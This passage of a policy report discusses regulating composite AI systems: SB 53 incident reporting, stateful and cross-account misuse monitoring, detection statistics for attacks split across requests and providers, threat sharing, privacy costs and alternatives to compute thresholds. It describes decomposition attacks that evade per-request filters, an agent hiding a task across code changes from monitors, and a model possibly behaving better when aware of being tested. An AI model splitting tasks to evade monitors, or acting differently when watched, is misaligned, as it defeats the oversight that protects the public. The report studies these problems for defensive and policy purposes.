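The result also depends on what else the attacker could have used. Claude 3 Haiku helped Llama 2 70B almost as much as Opus did. If both were available, Opus's developer could argue that its model made little difference because the attacker could have used Haiku, and Haiku's developer could make the same argument by pointing to Opus. Neither model would then count as a material contributor, even though the attacker needed one of them. (Anthropic makes both, but the same argument would work for two companies.)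 A sensible test would therefore compare the attack with one that had no help from any frontier model.

SB 53 supports that approach in a separate exclusion for information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use another company's model to qualify for this exclusion. It could still cite a textbook or a public code library, which might contain much of the ordinary code that an attacker needs.

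These questions matter less under SB 53 than they would have under SB 1047, where the answers could have determined whether a developer could release its model. Under SB 53, they mainly affect which risks a developer describes and which incidents it reports. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But if its model received only ordinary programming requests, the developer may never discover that the model was involved, so the 15 days may never begin.

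## Can providers recognise a task spread over many requests and companies?

A developer can report only the misuse it notices. A monitor that judges one request or one conversation at a time will miss tasks that look harmful only as a whole. Providers can catch more of these tasks by examining an account's history, though this will also flag some innocent people. Even then, each company sees only the requests that reach its own models.

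### Why does judging one request fail?

A filter that sees only the current request has to treat identical requests the same way, whoever sends them. Brown and colleagues give the example of people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. These people asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants do, so the filter can only block both groups or help both. The evidence of fraud lies in the combination of requests, such as one account being used to prepare applications under a dozen names.

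### How does stateful monitoring work?

In stateful monitoring, a provider keeps a history of each user's requests, checks them together for misuse and acts on the account. In Brown and colleagues' version, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) scores how harmful each request looks, and the system saves the account's 30 highest-scoring requests. When a new request arrives, a second classifier uses the saved requests together to label the user harmful or benign. If the label is harmful, the provider refuses the account's later requests.

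Saving the most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones preserves old evidence and keeps the list short enough for a model to read. Showing a monitor more history may not be enough. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed it, and only one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

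A person with several accounts has several histories, so some monitors also compare accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that converts each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then adds it to the group with the most similar average. If a million earlier requests form 1,000 groups, a new request needs 1,000 comparisons with group averages instead of a million with individual requests. Once a group contains enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. This happens rarely, so about 99% of requests have almost no delay.

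### How well does it detect split tasks?

The 2025 test measured whether detectors could distinguish pieces of dangerous questions, which models refuse, from pieces of similar questions that models answer. Brown and colleagues report the results as AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

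| Detector | Judging one request | Judging a user's history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.60 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, fine-tuned on the attack | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Split tasks were harder to detect than jailbreaks. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks as released and 0.89 after fine-tuning. Request history helped the larger model much more, probably because it is better at reasoning over many requests at once. False alarms rose considerably for every detector when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic.

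The share of misusers a provider would catch at a given false-alarm rate depends on how users' scores are distributed, as well as on the AUC. If the scores of harmful and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width, a provider with an AUC of 0.86 would catch about 21% of misusers when 1% of innocent users set off an alarm, and only 6% when 0.1% do. Catching 90% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would take an AUC of about 0.999.

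The 2026 study reports both rates for cyberattacks that were each spread over several accounts and hidden in simulated traffic. The attacks were a serious test because a weaker model, which solved none of the hacking tasks on its own, solved 37% to 40% of them by directing GPT-5.2 agents. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
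|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor that compared accounts also caught attacks about 30% earlier, which matters because a late refusal may come after most of the damage is done. Six people with full access to its workings then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of it. The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because people looking for one tend to try many variants.

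Both monitors ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, so a newer one might do better. But even in the harder setting, about 1% of the conversations were harmful, which is probably a far higher share than a large provider sees. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor helps catch distributed misuse but does not solve it.

### What happens when misuse is rare?

Suppose one user in 100,000 is a misuser, and a monitor detects 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 100 innocent users and has a 90% chance of finding the misuser. That makes a little over 100 innocent users for each misuser found. In general, if a share b of users are misusers, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the number of innocent users flagged per misuser found is

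(1 − b)f / (bd)

At the 6% detection rate estimated above, the same formula gives about 1,700 innocent users flagged for each misuser caught. Even with 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million to flag only one innocent user for each misuser caught.

A second check of flagged users can remove most of the false alarms. If reviewers clear 99% of the innocent users and recognise 90% of the misusers, only about 1.2 innocent users remain for each misuser found. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. It also requires someone to read about 100 innocent people's conversations for each misuser flagged. A flag is therefore a reasonable basis for a review but a poor one for an automatic ban.

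All of this assumes the provider knows which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when a provider can't link a determined attacker's identities, it can't both provide strong protection and keep the number of wrongly blocked users low.

### What do companies tell one another about threats?

One company can sometimes recognise a coordinated campaign by itself. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), OpenAI described stopping an effort, dating back to early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. But the NSA, CISA and FBI warn in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Chinese developers spread their collection of model outputs over several providers, so no single provider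 sees all of it.

Distillation differs from a split attack, but it is the best available test of whether rival providers can combine what they see. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary of a US bill from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, cites a case in which Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. That averages only about 670 exchanges per account, so someone has to connect the accounts to see the scale.

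The main channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (Frontier Model Forum, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve monitoring or to prepare for incidents.

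The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members shared security vulnerabilities, jailbreak collections and safety protocols in the first year. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and hacking requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The update gives no figures on attacks prevented and no example of companies linking the parts of a task split between them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had since begun using the Forum to detect distillation.

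To recognise a split task, providers would need more specific information than a list of known jailbreaks. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* mentions a think tank's suggestion that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which lets two companies find identical prompts without showing each other the words. Sharing hashes could expose a campaign that sends the same prompts to every company, but it is less useful for a split task, because each company receives a different part. Account details could show that the same person used two services, but the companies would still have to compare what that person asked.

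### What do law and competition hinder?

US antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and companies say it makes them cautious. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, told Congress that members had taken a conservative approach even to discussing how to identify distillation. Just Security quotes him as saying they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". In his written evidence, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

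Cybersecurity companies had the same worry a decade ago. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cyber threats. But a brief from the think tank FDD (2026) notes that the statement made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices, and that sharing large amounts of user data may add legal risk. Congress gave firmer protection in 2015, though only for traditional cyber threats. A stopgap measure keeps that protection in force only until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

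A bill introduced in July 2026, and summarised by Schiff's office, would give AI companies a similar defence. They could share information about certain serious risks, including help with biological or cyber weapons, but would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal. The bill would probably cover an attack on a power grid that was split across companies, but not a romance scam split in the same way.

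Not everyone agrees that the law needs to change. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether existing law already allows narrow safety cooperation. Writers at Just Security, who developed an earlier proposal and support the bill, concede that some sharing is presumably legal now and that uncertainty is the main obstacle. The strongest opposition is to a separate request from AI companies for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called that request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Providers need only exchange information to recognise split tasks, so Congress could allow that without allowing a joint slowdown.

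Even if the law were clearer, companies would still have commercial reasons not to report attacks. A report may reveal a weakness in a company's product or information about its customers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing soon loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or falling behind competitors. SpaceXAI, start-ups and smaller companies do not belong to the Forum, although it plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

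### What would identity checks add?

Monitoring an account's history works best if each person has one lasting account. Banks must verify who their customers are, and Brown and colleagues suggest that AI providers could build on those checks or introduce stronger ones. This would make new identities harder to obtain and accounts easier to connect. If several companies used the same verified identity, they could tell when they shared a customer.

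Checks on users could also reduce false alarms. Many of the innocent people a monitor flags will probably be professionals, such as security testers and biologists, whose ordinary work resembles misuse. If a provider knows that a user's job is to test a hospital's defences, it can take that into account when judging requests that would otherwise look suspicious. Some developers already give vetted cyber defenders special access, as OpenAI does through Trusted Access for Cyber.

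An identity check shows who opened an account, but not what happens to the answers. Many people also use a model through another company's app, and the model's provider may then know the app's developer but none of its users.

### How serious is the privacy objection?

People tell chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble, political views and unpublished work. Stateful monitoring requires the provider to keep some of this and search it for signs of misuse, sometimes by comparing conversations from unrelated users. The records could leak, or a government could demand them to find dissidents. People who know that a provider is analysing their questions together may stop asking legitimate ones. Compulsory identity checks would end anonymous use and exclude people without accepted documents. Sun and colleagues also list lost access and privacy among the drawbacks of stronger identity checks.

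Sharing a blocklist between companies makes mistakes more harmful. If six companies each wrongly flag 0.1% of users, and their mistakes are independent, someone who uses all six has about a 0.6% chance of being wrongly flagged by at least one. With a shared blocklist, that one mistake can lock the person out of all six.

Providers can reduce the harm monitoring does to innocent users by deleting histories quickly, letting software do the first check, limiting human review to the gravest risks and allowing appeals. Anthropic's Clio system, which groups millions of conversation snippets to reveal coordinated abuse, is designed to protect privacy, but Brown and colleagues note that it has no published figures on detection. Monitoring is easiest to justify for rare harms that could kill many people. It is much harder to justify reading the conversations of 100 innocent people to find one person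 committing minor fraud.

### What stays invisible on private hardware?

Even perfect sharing between providers would cover only models that run on their servers. If the attacker's weak model runs privately, as in Brown and colleagues' scenario, the strong model's provider sees only the parts of the task that the weak model couldn't do alone, and these may be the most innocent-looking parts. It doesn't see the original request or the finished product.

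A student who only reads a model's answers can leave the same request history as someone who feeds them to a private model. If the two users differ only in what they do with the answers afterwards, a better classifier can't tell them apart.

Providers may see less of an attacker's work as open models improve. According to Just Security, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed models on hacking in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. Once an open model can do every part of a task, the attacker doesn't need to send any requests that a provider could monitor.

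## What could regulators assess besides one model and its training compute?

Regulators could assess what a model can do, how much computation people spend running it, the company that trained it, the firms that build on it, the requests it receives, or the things an attacker would target. Each option covers some of the four kinds of composition (repeated calls to one model, different models, tools and retrieval, and derivative models) but not others. The three cases used above to compare existing laws can also help test these options: a start-up that chains three modest open models into a hacking agent, a firm that builds a programming agent around a rented frontier model, and a private person who pairs a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a permissive one.

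### Compute first, then capability tests

Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter. They accept that capability tests and risk estimates track risk better, but point out that regulators can't get these easily or early enough to decide which models to look at. If a law requires safeguards because of compute alone, they think developers should be able to drop them once they prove unnecessary.

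Regulators could assess combinations of models at the testing stage. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which two groups of novices, one with a model and one without, simulate the main steps of a biological attack. Such a test could cover combinations if both groups also had a second model. But only models above the threshold reach this stage, so nobody would have to test the start-up's three models or the agent built from them.

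The filter also misses some strong models. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that laws cover large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP, though it expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors. That threshold would cover more of the strong models that people use as components, but not the start-up's models, which took 5 × 10^24 FLOP each to train.

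The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct a federal standards body to define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks. Such a definition could remain useful as algorithms improve. But a developer would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires tests, so regulators would still want an easy first check, and compute is the obvious candidate.

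### Thresholds that count inference

Ord's compromise is a second, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. If it were set at 10^24 FLOP, it could cover all three of the start-up's models. But many current models have had such training, so the lower threshold would become the main one. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000 at 2024 prices, which many small companies can afford. The compromise would give each developer duties for its own model but would not require anyone to test the agent.

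A law could instead count the compute people use for inference, but this varies between jobs run on the same model. Ord points out that someone can use 1,000 times the normal amount on a hard mathematics problem and the normal amount on everything else. If one request in a million gets 100,000 times the normal compute, average use rises by only 10%. A rule based on averages would therefore miss the rare, compute-heavy jobs that matter most for misuse. Regulators could catch these with a rule that applies to single jobs, but someone would have to measure every job, including those on private hardware.

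### The dispute over measuring capability directly

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring the result of training instead of the computation that went into it. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for a shared measure based on how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, a model's loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a better model has a lower one. Developers can measure this after pre-training, before they use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

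Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, with proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each one. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) dismissed this as a fancy way of having no limits, since the limits would keep moving.

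Loss has a clear advantage over compute because a better algorithm lowers a model's loss without raising its training compute. A limit on loss would therefore reflect the efficiency that kept most of the year's Claude models under 10^26 FLOP. It would also reflect the recent faster fall in loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. OpenAI's newest internal model has a loss of 0.732, so at the recent rate a successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. Pachocki, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

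Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. He compared the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) report these figures:

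| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that other kinds of training could already turn existing pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

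Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text however capable it is. They think auditors would probably notice anything so crude but could find subtler cases hard to judge.

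He also warns that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary. The largest model showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the test.

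The problem of comparing companies is easier to solve. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 125 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

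Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss as a first standard that developers could improve, but they prefer other ways to slow development. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in place and could advance very quickly once it was lifted or broken.

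Scaffolds get little attention in this dispute, and loss doesn't measure their effect. Developers calculate loss from one model's predictions on a fixed text, so connecting the model to a search engine or a second model doesn't change it. Regulators can use loss to assess some derivative models, because a merged or distilled model has its own loss, regardless of how much compute went into the models it was made from. But removing a model's refusals may barely affect how well it predicts text, so loss may not reveal that change.

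A capability score can reflect the effect of scaffolds if testers run the benchmarks with tools and repeated attempts, but it then depends on how they set up the test. According to 机器之心, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so the scores are not strictly comparable. A single score can also hide the one skill that a model would contribute to a combination. Of Kaplan's three measures, the effect on research comes closest to assessing a composite system, because it depends on a company's models, scaffolds, tools and staff together.

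### Rules for the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. For example, a law could cover any company whose annual spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount. By their count, five to ten US firms build frontier systems.

One of their reasons is that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so the risks come partly from the scaffold and the inference compute. Another is that small models can be very capable. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

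They also expect training compute to become harder to define. Should it include runs that fail and restart? If a model keeps learning while people use it, does its training ever end? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does the law also cover the next model built with it? On the first question, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends counting repeated and abandoned work, since developers could otherwise leave out much of their work. But states might answer these questions differently. A spending rule avoids most of them, though it raises others, such as how to treat subsidiaries and joint ventures.

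Rules for a company can cover everything it does, including all four kinds of composition by its own staff. This includes activities not tied to a particular model, such as protecting valuable algorithms or watching for employees who sabotage safety systems. SB 53 only partly regulates at the company level, because even a company with huge revenue has no duties under it unless it trains a model above the compute threshold.

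Some of this is already happening voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

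When companies grant access voluntarily, they can limit what evaluators publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A regulator could require companies to show it such evidence in confidence. Another option, which Lawfare says the US executive branch is considering, is an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to federal court.

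Company rules could require the supplier of the programming agent's model to study what customers build. The rules would not cover the start-up or the private person, who spend far too little to fall under them. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't present company rules as the only rules AI needs.

### Duties for downstream developers

Regulators could reach assembled systems more directly by regulating the people who assemble them. Williams and colleagues (2025) consider downstream developers, who fine-tune, modify or build scaffolds around another company's model. As Ansari summarises their position, governments should start with voluntary guidance and duties for the original developers, and only later regulate downstream developers directly.

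This order makes sense for the firm with the programming agent, because the model's developer has the staff to test it and can set conditions for customers. It works less well for the start-up. The developers of its three open models may have no duties and can't control what people do with the weights, so only a direct rule would cover the agent.

The main drawback is the number of businesses involved, since almost any app that uses a model could count. A narrower law could apply only to products sold for dangerous purposes, such as breaking into networks, or require builders to tell the model's developer if a scaffold greatly increases a dangerous ability. The reporting requirement would be a small burden and would give developers information they now lack. Neither option would help with systems that people combine privately, since the builders would have to report themselves.

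### Oversight of use

Ansari examines 20 ways to govern inference by monitoring use, verifying what a provider or model is doing, or enforcing limits. Fifteen have commercial foundations, meaning at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. This is a lower standard than being ready to enforce a law. Ansari based the ratings on evidence from four vendors. A second person checked only seven of the ratings, agreeing with five and rating the other two one step less ready.

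More importantly, the paper assesses the mechanisms against adversaries at three levels of capability in four roles: the model's developer, the company that runs it, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it or builds a scaffold. The 15 mechanisms are ready for use only against users of low to medium capability, and only when the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, because that state would control the computers and the records. Fine-tuning removes safeguards inside the model, but controls on the platform around it can survive.

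Overseeing how models are used can catch repeated calls and tool use on a provider's own servers, whatever the model's training compute. It works less well when different models run in different places, because even stateful monitoring shows a provider only its own model's part of the work. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does.

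### Protecting the targets

Governments can also make attacks harder without assessing AI. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before shipping. These checks work the same way whether the customer's plan came from one model, ten models or a textbook. They need nearly every supplier to take part, may delay legitimate research, and protect only against harm that requires ordering DNA.

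Faster software repair has the same advantage, because a corrected flaw is useless to an attacker however they found it. If the share of computers without the correction halves every h days, the share still exposed after t days is 2^(−t/h). When attackers need ten days to develop an attack, 79% of computers are still exposed if h is 30 days, but only 25% if h is five. If AI then cuts the attackers' time to two days and h stays at five, the exposed share rises from 25% to 76%. Getting it back to 25% would require reducing h to one day. Defenders therefore have to speed up by the same factor as attackers to keep the exposed share from rising. Hospitals and factories may find this especially hard, because they can't always restart their machines to install a correction.

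Some harms have no such target. A browser can block a fraudulent page no matter which model wrote the email linking to it, but there is no equivalent check for someone who persuades a lonely person to send money.

### The case for leaving thresholds as they are

All of these alternatives require more judgment than a compute threshold, which is simple and burdens few firms. Current thresholds can also affect composite systems. If a system's strongest model is above the threshold, that model's developer must assess risks and can restrict access, which may limit what anyone can build with it.

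This case is stronger in the EU than in the US. After McCandlish's disclosure, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP looks less reliable even for strong single models, and Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding it in one training run. The disclosure also weakens Erben and colleagues' 2025 proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, because most of the year's Claude models would then fall below it. Lowering the US threshold to 10^25 would keep the rule simple and restore some of its coverage, but it would not make anyone assess the systems that people build from the models.

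The table shows which kinds of composition each approach could catch. "If tested" means that the result depends on whether testers include that kind.

| Approach | What regulators assess | Repeated calls | Different models | Tools and retrieval | Derivative models | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present thresholds | One model's training compute | No | No | No | Partly | Miss assembled systems and efficient models |
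| Compute filter, then capability tests | What models above the threshold can do | If tested | If tested | If tested | If tested | No tests below the threshold |
| Thresholds that count inference | Training compute and expected or actual inference | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Hard to measure, and cover many small developers |
| Limits on loss | How well a pre-trained model predicts text | No | No | No | Partly | Miss gains from reinforcement learning |
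| Limits on a capability score | Benchmark results after all training | If tested | If tested | If tested | If tested | Depend on how testers set up the model |
| Company rules | A large developer's activities | Its own | Its own | Its own | Its own | Miss small firms and private users |
| Downstream duties | Modified models and assembled systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Affect many businesses and miss private use |
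| Oversight of use | Activity on providers' servers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Intrudes on privacy and misses private hardware |
| Protection of targets | Orders, software and other points of attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs separate defences for each kind of harm |
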